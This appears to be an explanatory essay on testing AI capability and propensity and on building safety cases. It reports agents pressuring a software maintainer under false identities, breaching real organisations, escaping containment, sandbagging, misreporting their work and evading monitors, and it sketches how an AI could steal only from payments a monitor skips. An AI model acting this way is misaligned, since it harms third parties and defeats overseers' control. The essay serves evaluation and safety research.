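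### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

In April 2026 AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a capability test of an Anthropic model. The test used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI directed the model to attack the network, gave it access, and allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

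Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI also uses shorter exercises that test particular skills, and Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of the expert-level ones. But a long attack is harder to complete than any single step in it. A model with a 96 per cent chance of success at each of 32 steps, and no retries, would complete all of them only about 27 per cent of the time.

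One completion was enough to show that Mythos Preview could carry out the attack in that network. The seven failures don't change this, though they do matter for judging how reliable the model is. Even so, someone who could run it ten times, with a 30 per cent chance of success each time, would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success.

The completions show only what the model can do on networks like the simulated one, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended systems once it has network access, but says it cannot be sure about well-defended ones. A model that reaches the end through a flaw in the test has shown only that it can find that flaw, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

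The same model failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office computing part, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The April failure on Cooling Tower therefore did not establish a lasting limit on what such models could do.

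Repeated failure is weak evidence that a model can't do a task, even if the model stays the same. A model with a 1 in 10 chance of success on each attempt will fail ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time. It might also do better with more computing time, since AISI found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving as it approached the 100-million-token limit.

The rise from 3 completions of The Last Ones to 6 is weak evidence that the newer version is better. If both versions were equally good and completed nine attempts between them, the newer one would lead by at least this much nearly one time in five. The completions of Cooling Tower are more informative, because they show that at least one version of the model can do something that nobody had seen any model do.

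### PropensityBench

A model that can't yet do something dangerous might still be inclined to do it. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested for this inclination by giving models ready-made simulated abilities.

In each scenario, the model acts as an agent in a workplace. It has a task and two tools that are supposed to finish it. One tool is safe, and the other does something dangerous in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or self-proliferation, which includes an AI copying itself or gathering resources for itself. The model's instructions name the dangerous tool, forbid its use and describe the damage it would do. Both tools only simulate their effects. The dangerous one needs no further information to work, so the model needs no expertise to choose it.

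The safe tool never works. Whenever the model calls it correctly, it returns an error message about a fault in the underlying software. The model can keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool. It also receives up to twelve messages that apply increasing pressure and come from increasingly senior people. The six kinds of pressure are deadlines, financial losses, a shortage of computing resources, threats to restrict or replace the agent, offers of more authority, and assurances that hardly anyone is checking. The benchmark has 979 scenarios with six versions each, or 5,874 tests in total.

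Sehwag and colleagues tested twelve models. The table shows how often five of them used the forbidden tool, and the average for all twelve. In the last column, the tool had a harmless-sounding name, but the warnings about it were the same.

| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Up to full pressure, harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
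| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash looked almost equally safe without pressure. With pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool more than six times as often. Anyone who tested only without pressure would have missed this difference, which is why, on the dispositional account, testers should vary the context.

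When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the dangerous tool, the models answered "no" over 99 per cent of the time on average. These answers were a poor guide to whether the models would follow the rule. The effect of the tool's name suggests that some models responded more to alarming words than to the description of the damage. Changing the name nearly quadrupled the rate at which o4-mini used the tool.

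Pressure may not explain the whole increase from 18.6 to 46.9 per cent. Without pressure, a model has up to 12 turns in which to use the forbidden tool. In a full run it has up to 156, and Sehwag and colleagues count the run as harmful if the model uses the tool even once. A model with a 5 per cent chance of using the tool in each of the 13 rounds, whatever the messages contain, would have a 49 per cent chance of using it at least once in the run.

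For several models, most uses of the forbidden tool came immediately after a message arrived, which is some evidence that the messages prompted them. But each message also started a new round of turns, so the timing doesn't fully separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the extra turns. A comparison group that received twelve neutral reminders would help separate them.

The rates also apply only when the safe route is blocked. An AI that gave up at that point would have behaved well, and GPT-4o gave up in about half of the rounds. To predict how often a model would do harm in a real office, we would need to know how often its safe tools fail and how hard people press it to finish anyway. A model may also have suspected that the scenarios were artificial. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that future tests use real tools in a sealed environment.

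They also compared the models' results with a popular rating of general ability and found a correlation of only about 0.10. They conclude that more capable models are not inherently safer. A dozen models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction, and all of these date from mid-2025 or earlier. Still, the result does not support the idea that developers can rely on propensities to improve on their own as models become more capable.

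### Predicting behaviour from capability and propensity together

If capability and propensity are separate properties, a forecast that uses both should be better than one that uses only capability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this with the model in which a question suits systems whose propensity falls within a certain range.

To measure propensities, the researchers wrote questions easy enough that models would rarely answer wrongly for lack of ability. They then instructed twelve models to show each propensity at seven levels, for example from very reckless to very cautious. The measured level usually followed the instructions closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9 for most combinations of model and propensity. Without these instructions, the models differed. For example, Llama 3.2 was strongly inclined to take risks, while Llama 3.3 was somewhat inclined to avoid them.

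A propensity measured this way is a property of the model and its instructions together. The school's AI might be careful under one set of instructions and reckless under another, so a tester has to use the school's own instructions.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues next trained a program to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One version used the question's demands on each of 18 capabilities. Another also used the strengths of the propensities that the question suited. They scored each version by how often it would give a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

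On benchmarks left out of the program's training, information about propensities raised the score by an average of 0.019, or about two more correct comparisons in every hundred. The score improved for 10 of the 12 models. On new questions from benchmarks included in training, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance.

According to the paper's abstract, propensities and capabilities together predict behaviour better than either does alone. The main experiments compare capabilities alone with the combination, so they support the claim that adding propensities improves a forecast based on capabilities. They don't show how well propensities alone would predict behaviour, and they measure correct answers rather than harmful choices. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks where an AI acts on its own, but they leave this to future work.

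### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

In July 2026, a capability test accidentally produced evidence about propensities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full capabilities, and had connected the agents to the open internet so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the task and took action against real people or organisations.

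In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the runs.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, most of them in one sustained effort by a single agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in the same run. Counting runs is therefore more informative than counting actions. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3 per cent. The other five models took no unsanctioned action in their combined 44 runs.

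These rates come from an unusual context. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the task's limits. OpenAI adds that the instructions named several systems as out of bounds but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI thinks these conditions contributed to the behaviour but do not fully explain it. In some runs, an agent took unsanctioned action even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

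AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. If an agent believed the maintainer was part of the exercise, its conduct is weaker evidence of what it would knowingly do to a real person. But the maintainer was real either way, so an AI that mistakes real life for a test can be dangerous even if it would never knowingly harm anyone.

The runs prove that an AI could pressure a stranger under a false identity, because an agent did so. Attempts to put malicious code into software that people use failed, so the runs don't prove that an AI could do this. AISI warns that several attempts came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on human vigilance.

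### Two models that change places

AISI has since studied similar behaviour in simulations, where an attack cannot affect anyone. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs depend on) without permission more often than previous OpenAI models did.

In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a test in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that the more serious kind of misconduct was about half as common in Astra as in Sol, but the two milder kinds were almost equally common in both.

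These results are compatible, because s(H | c) can be lower for Astra than for Sol in one context and higher in another. The wording of a task is part of its context. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* reports that, in an earlier set of AISI simulations, Astra took malicious actions up to 12 per cent of the time when it was unclear whether the internet was in bounds. We can't conclude from any one of these tests that Astra is generally safer or more dangerous than Sol.

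Astra's training may have removed misconduct in situations like those in OpenAI's tests without removing whatever leads to it elsewhere. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who investigated another of the summer's incidents, suspects something similar. Transformer quotes him as saying that he is not encouraged when particular kinds of misbehaviour fall from a high rate to about zero, because this looks like "papering over specific problems". Testers could check this by putting both models in situations unlike any that OpenAI used. If Astra's advantage disappeared there, Greenblatt's explanation would be more likely.

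Two models can also behave differently in a simulated attack partly because one is more capable. Suppose both models attempt an attack in 30 per cent of runs, but one always succeeds and the other succeeds one time in five. A tester who counts only completed attacks will record rates of 30 per cent and 6 per cent, even though the models are equally inclined to attack. To compare their inclinations, she needs to count the attempts as well.

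### What a clean record rules out

The five models that took no unsanctioned action on the live internet had about nine runs each. To see how little this establishes, suppose that an AI has a probability p of making a harmful choice in each run, and that n independent runs contain no harmful choice. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

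(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

This value is the 95 per cent upper limit. If the true rate were higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. For nine runs, the limit is about 28 per cent, which is higher than the rate at which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action.

If an AI makes no harmful choices in 1,000 test runs, the upper limit on its rate of harmful choices is about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 harmful choices.

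| Runs without a harmful choice | 95% upper limit on the rate | Harmful choices in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But the test cannot distinguish an AI that never does harm from one that does it once in 100,000 uses. The second AI would have a 99 per cent chance of passing 1,000 runs, and would then make about ten harmful choices in a million uses.

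The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the tester at the school writes ten scenarios and runs each a hundred times, she has 1,000 runs but only ten situations. She may learn a great deal about those ten, but if she drew them at random from the situations the school meets, the limit on the share in which the AI would steal is still 26 per cent. In AISI's runs on the live internet, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so one run could affect the next.

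The limit also applies only if real use resembles the test. Suppose the tester gives the AI only tasks it can complete honestly, but in real use 5 per cent of tasks are impossible because of a mistake in the instructions, and the AI makes a harmful choice in 20 per cent of those. It would then make 10,000 harmful choices in a million uses, more than three times the limit from 1,000 clean runs. More runs of the same test would not reveal the problem, because none of them would include an impossible task.

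The limit can weaken in the same way if the AI recognises when it is being tested. If it recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, only one run in ten can show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. After 1,000 clean runs, its rate of harmful choices in real use could be as high as 3 per cent. If it recognises every test, the clean runs put no limit on that rate.

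## How safety claims go wrong when the two questions are confused

Developers use test results like these to support claims that an AI is safe enough to train or release. Suppose the firm that supplies the school's payments AI tells the head teacher that the AI will not steal. This could be true because the AI doesn't know how to steal, because the bank blocks transfers to unknown accounts, or because the AI would never try. She needs to know which reason applies, because each could stop being true in a different way. An update could teach the AI how to steal, a clerk could lift the bank's block, or an urgent email could lead the AI to try.

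In other industries, engineers set out such reasons in a safety case, a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) works out what one might look like for advanced AI. The developer first names the outcomes it must prevent, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaving the company's servers. It then argues that the chance of catastrophe over a set period is below a threshold, for example 0.1 per cent.

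### Three premises for a safety claim

Clymer and colleagues give three reasons someone might not steal a diamond. He might be an infant who cannot walk yet, he might be in jail, or he might be somebody who does not steal. They call the matching arguments about AI "inability", "control" and "trustworthiness".

| Premise | In the terms used here | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot do the harm (inability) | H is empty in any surroundings the AI could realistically be in | A new skill, or one that testers missed |
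| Its surroundings prevent the harm (control) | H is empty while certain restrictions hold | A gap in the restrictions, or a restriction that nobody switched on |
| The AI would not choose the harm (trustworthiness) | H is not empty, but s(H \| c) is very low in the contexts the AI will meet | A context unlike those in the tests |

Monitoring belongs with the surroundings, because a monitor that always stops a certain theft in time takes that theft out of H.

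Clymer and colleagues add a fourth kind of argument, deference, in which the head of a security firm says that the diamond is safe. For AI, the adviser would be another AI system whose judgement people had reason to trust. The adviser's word is evidence that the diamond is safe, but if the adviser is right, the reason must still be that the robber is too weak, locked up or honest.

An inability argument has to hold even if the developer gave the model away and removed every restriction. Since nobody can safely ask a model to cause a catastrophe, testers use a harmless "proxy task" that the model would have to be able to do before it could cause one. For example, a model that cannot open an account on an online marketplace for small jobs probably cannot support itself on the internet. Testers must show that the harm requires the proxy task, that the model fails the task even after extra training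 on it, and that they themselves are nearly as good as an attacker, or the AI itself, at thinking of ways to cause the harm.

Control also depends on the AI's limits, because the AI must be unable to get around the restrictions. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) therefore predicts that arguments from inability and from control will both eventually fail. Once an AI's skill is comparable to that of human experts, testers cannot easily claim that their own attacks are as good as any it could devise. As AI systems become more capable, developers may thus have to rely more on trustworthiness, the premise they find hardest to establish. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) found no well-established methods for supporting arguments from control or trustworthiness.

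OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for its results. OpenAI treats full safety cases as something to work towards, because it doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

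According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's training guidelines have three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training is meant to affect what a model would choose, while containment and monitoring are external to the model. None of these relies on the model being too weak to do harm. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any of them should be able to veto the training run. The guidelines do not cover internal use or release, so a safety case that justifies training a model would not be enough to justify releasing it.

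In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies most on isolation and monitoring. It relies more on alignment as the model gains wider access.

### Good behaviour read as inability

Suppose the supplier of a school's payment AI shows the head teacher a year of correct payments and tells her that the AI "can't" steal. The records may be good evidence about what the AI chooses to do when it pays ordinary bills, but they don't show that it is unable to steal. Nobody has tested that, and it would matter if a criminal obtained a copy of the AI and retrained it to help him.

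A language model's refusal can also be mistaken for inability. To check whether the model lacks the skill, Clymer and colleagues recommend training it on human demonstrations of a proxy task and testing it again. A little extra training might overcome a model's reluctance, but it is less likely to supply a skill the model lacks altogether.

This check can fail too, if the demonstrations show one method when the model knows another or if there are too few of them. Clymer and colleagues also suggest that a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training to hide what it can do. They acknowledge that researchers do not understand well when such training brings out everything a model can do.

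A tester might read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is failing on purpose. This check has become less reliable for GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that could underperform undetected when researchers told it to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. So if Astra fails a test and its reasoning shows no sign of deliberate failure, the result is somewhat weaker evidence of inability than it would have been for Sol.

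### A dangerous capability read as an intention

A likely example of the opposite mistake also involves Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in early August 2026 it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. That is weaker than saying Astra had them, and it implies nothing about whether Astra would use them without permission.

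Later that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) interpreted this as a signal that Astra was showing signs of misalignment, meaning that it acted against its developers' intended goals. But Altman was comparing what OpenAI's models could do with the company's progress on safety. He could have written the same sentence about a model that had behaved perfectly in every test, because more capable models need better safeguards even if they behave well.

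Axios's inference about Astra was faulty, but its conclusion may still have been true. OpenAI models had attacked another company the month before, which is evidence about how such models choose. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra respected limits on its tasks better than Sol did, but this does not settle how an earlier version behaved in August.

People who make this inference may fix the wrong problem. If a model can break into computers but does so only when someone asks it to, making it more obedient will not protect anyone from a criminal who uses it. The developer needs to make it refuse such requests, or restrict who can use it. OpenAI strengthened its protections for Astra against both misuse and misalignment.

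### An old finding of inability that no longer holds

In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that evaluations indicated the AI systems of the time could not escape to an unmonitored server or survive and replicate profitably on the internet. They wrote that these systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing unacceptable outcomes anywhere they could plausibly end up. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that by July 2026, two OpenAI models had escaped containment, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

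These events do not refute the 2024 statement, which was about the systems of 2024, but citing it now as evidence about current models would be a serious mistake. Findings can also become outdated much faster. AISI's April result for Mythos Preview on the simulated industrial control system was out of date by May, when AISI tested a newer version.

Clymer and colleagues require developers to show that an AI will remain incapable of causing the harm for as long as the safety case applies, even if the AI learns from its users or people modify it. One way to show a margin of safety is to test the AI on easier versions of the dangerous task. Suppose the harm requires work that would take a skilled person 16 hours, and a model can manage tasks of up to one hour. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every four months, the model's successors will reach 16 hours in 16 months. If a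 new set of tools immediately doubles what the model can manage, 12 months remain. The developer should give the finding an expiry date, and bring it forward when the model gets new tools.

The date is hard to estimate because a model's performance depends partly on the software around it, which people can improve without changing the model. Clymer and colleagues expect that testers will usually fail to find the best such software for a given task. *Safety cases for frontier AI* lists how to treat improvements made after release as an open question. The developer can withdraw the model when the margin becomes too small if it holds the only copy of the weights, but not if it has published them.

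A developer can make a similar mistake by relying on a measure that misses some kinds of progress. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes an OpenAI proposal for agreed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while becoming more capable.

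### Isolation that was not there

Testers ask a model to attack a simulated company to find out how skilled it is, so they can't assume it is incapable. They have also told it to attack, so they can't count on it to decline. The safety of the test therefore depends almost entirely on the environment the model runs in.

In 2026 that premise failed at more than one company. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The models' skills and choices affected how much harm they did, but the claim that the tests were safe was wrong because the models could reach real organisations.

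The premise failed at OpenAI in July, when its models attacked Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR, which studies the abilities of AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents could therefore reach both the internet and one another. Spera's theorem implies that tests of single agents could not have ruled out an attack by 700 of them together.

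An OpenAI model also accessed an Australian health system's database, according to The Free Press Journal. On 20 September, a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, whereas in the September incident the model found a gap in restrictions that were in place. Testers may catch a misconfigured connection by trying to reach the internet from inside the test before they start it. They may need help from an equally capable model to find a gap that only a very capable model would notice. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its training systems, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. It concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should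 not rely on isolation alone.

These incidents are weaker evidence of what the models would choose in ordinary work, because the models may have mistaken real targets for part of the exercise, as in AISI's runs on the live internet. In the Hugging Face case, METR thought the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

### Why OpenAI released one Astra and held back another

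On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a cyber capability rating of Critical, the company's highest. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

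OpenAI therefore could not defend the release by claiming that Astra was unable to do serious harm. Instead, it cited stronger protections around the model and tests in which Astra stayed within its authorised tasks better than Sol did. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI delayed some training until it had improved isolation, monitoring and alignment training. These measures address the model's surroundings and its choices but do not make it less skilled at finding security flaws.

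Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) attributes the decision to alignment tests. The new version was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately report what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first.

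OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a Critical rating for what it could do, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. Releasing the model with the Critical rating and holding back the other would seem odd if we ranked both on a single scale of danger. Neither the rating nor the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is enough to tell us which model is more dangerous. The news reports compare GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor but do not give its rate of deception, which could have been one task in ten or one in ten thousand.

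The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes the report and welcomes the cancellation. Reusing the base model makes sense if OpenAI thinks the final stages of training caused the problem, or at least that more training can correct it. More training would probably not help if the problem were simply that the base model was too capable.

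By December, according to InfoCom, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, were arguing that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. An AI can mean well and still choose a policy in H, because H depends on what the policy would cause. If people cannot follow the AI's work, they may not notice the mistake in time. A claim about choice therefore has to be about how often the AI selects harmful policies, and evidence of good intentions supports it only in part.

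### Two premises in one system card

Before a release, developers publish their test results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 combines a premise about capability with one about choice. It reports that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties.

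Anthropic needs both premises to apply its earlier judgement of Fable 5 to Opus 5. It could not do so if Opus 5 were no more capable than Fable 5 but more willing to deceive people, or if Opus 5 behaved like Fable 5 in tests but could do far more damage when it misbehaved. Even if both premises hold, a model that is "not more capable overall" could still be better at one dangerous task and worse at several harmless ones. Any mistake that Anthropic made about Fable 5 would also carry over to its judgement of Opus 5.

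*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* raises a related concern about an earlier model. Anthropic did not write a new risk report for Opus 4.8, on the grounds that it did not advance capabilities beyond Mythos Preview. The essay argues that Anthropic's verdict of very low alignment risk depends on behavioural tests that may not measure what they are supposed to, and that the model may have recognised as tests. AI systems also did some of the judging. The essay concludes that the reassurance goes further than the evidence in some places, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

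Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how a safety claim can depend on a model's surroundings. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable 5.1 has additional ones that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A customer who hears that Fable 5.1 "cannot" do one of these tasks therefore hasn't learned whether Mythos 5.1 can.

### Combining the premises

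The chance of harm can be much lower than any single test result suggests, because the AI has to be able to do the harm and also choose to do it:

P(harm) = P(available) × P(chosen | available).

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the payments AI could empty the school's account unnoticed. She also thinks that, if it could, there is a 0.02 chance that it would. The chance of theft is then 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

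The formula is always correct, but the 0.02 has to be the chance that an AI able to steal would choose to. Imagine 1,000 AI systems that all got the same results on a capability test and a propensity test. All failed the capability test, but 100 could steal anyway. Twenty of the 1,000 would steal if they could. If those 20 are spread evenly across the 1,000, two of them are among the 100 that can steal, so two systems would commit a theft.

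But some systems may have failed the capability test on purpose, and a system that hides its ability to steal is more likely than others to be planning to use it. If all 20 systems that would choose to steal are among the 100 that can, then 20 of the 1,000 would commit a theft, ten times as many as if ability and willingness were independent. If the tester estimated the probabilities of ability and willingness separately, as 0.1 and 0.02, she cannot tell from them how many systems have both, and the true probability of theft could be anything from 0 to 0.02.

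| Would-be thieves among the 100 systems that can steal | Chance of theft |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.02 |

The 0.02 may also be too low. An AI that recognises the capability test and deliberately fails it may also recognise the propensity test and behave well until it is over. Both results would then be falsely reassuring for the same reason, and repeating the tests would not reveal the error. This is one reason to follow OpenAI's recommendation that developers track whether models recognise tests and set a threshold for blocking the run.

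Each added safeguard brings another probability to multiply and raises the same difficulty. Suppose a monitor misses 5 per cent of attempted thefts because it skips one payment in 20. Multiplying by 5 per cent appears to reduce the chance of a successful theft from 0.002 to 0.0001. But if the AI can tell which payments the monitor skips and steals only from those, the monitor will never catch it, and the chance remains 0.002.

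Astra misbehaved less than Sol in OpenAI's tests, but it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage. If a new model attempted half as many harmful actions as the old one but the monitors missed three times as large a share of them, 1.5 times as many would go undetected. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to tell whether anything like this is true of Astra.

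Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes how OpenAI combines monitoring, alignment and security measures so that it does not depend on any one of them. Such layers help most when they fail for different reasons. A daily limit that the bank enforces on the school's payments works even if the AI has hidden a skill, as long as the AI cannot change the limit. But a monitor that relies on the AI's written reasoning may fail in the same cases in which the propensity tests were misleading.

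### What a safety claim should state

"The payments AI is safe" doesn't tell the head teacher what to check or when to worry. To be useful to her, the claim should state:

- The options. Which harmful policies could the AI carry out with its present tools and permissions, and what prevents the others?
- The conditions. What requests, pressures, safeguards and surroundings does the claim cover, and for how long?
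- The evidence on choice. How did the AI behave when a harmful option was available, and could it have known that it was in a test?
- The expected rate. How often would it do the harm under those conditions, and how uncertain is the estimate?

The supplier benefits from a reassuring answer and may leave out a route to harm without noticing. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators also read a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. They also want auditors to keep checking the safety case after release and withdraw approval if it no longer holds.

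For the school, the supplier might write: "The AI can pay a false invoice from any approved firm, but the bank blocks payments to anyone else and limits each payment to $500. We tested the AI on 3,000 simulated bills, drawn at random from the kinds the school receives, including urgent emails and bills that it could not settle honestly. It could have made an improper payment on any of them but made none. We found no sign that it recognised the test, though we cannot rule this out. If it behaves the same way in real use, we are 95 per cent confident that it will make improper payments on fewer than 1 in 1,000 bills. At 2,000 bills a year, the expected loss is at most $1,000. This claim expires in six months, or sooner if anyone updates the model, adds an approved firm or changes the bank's limits."
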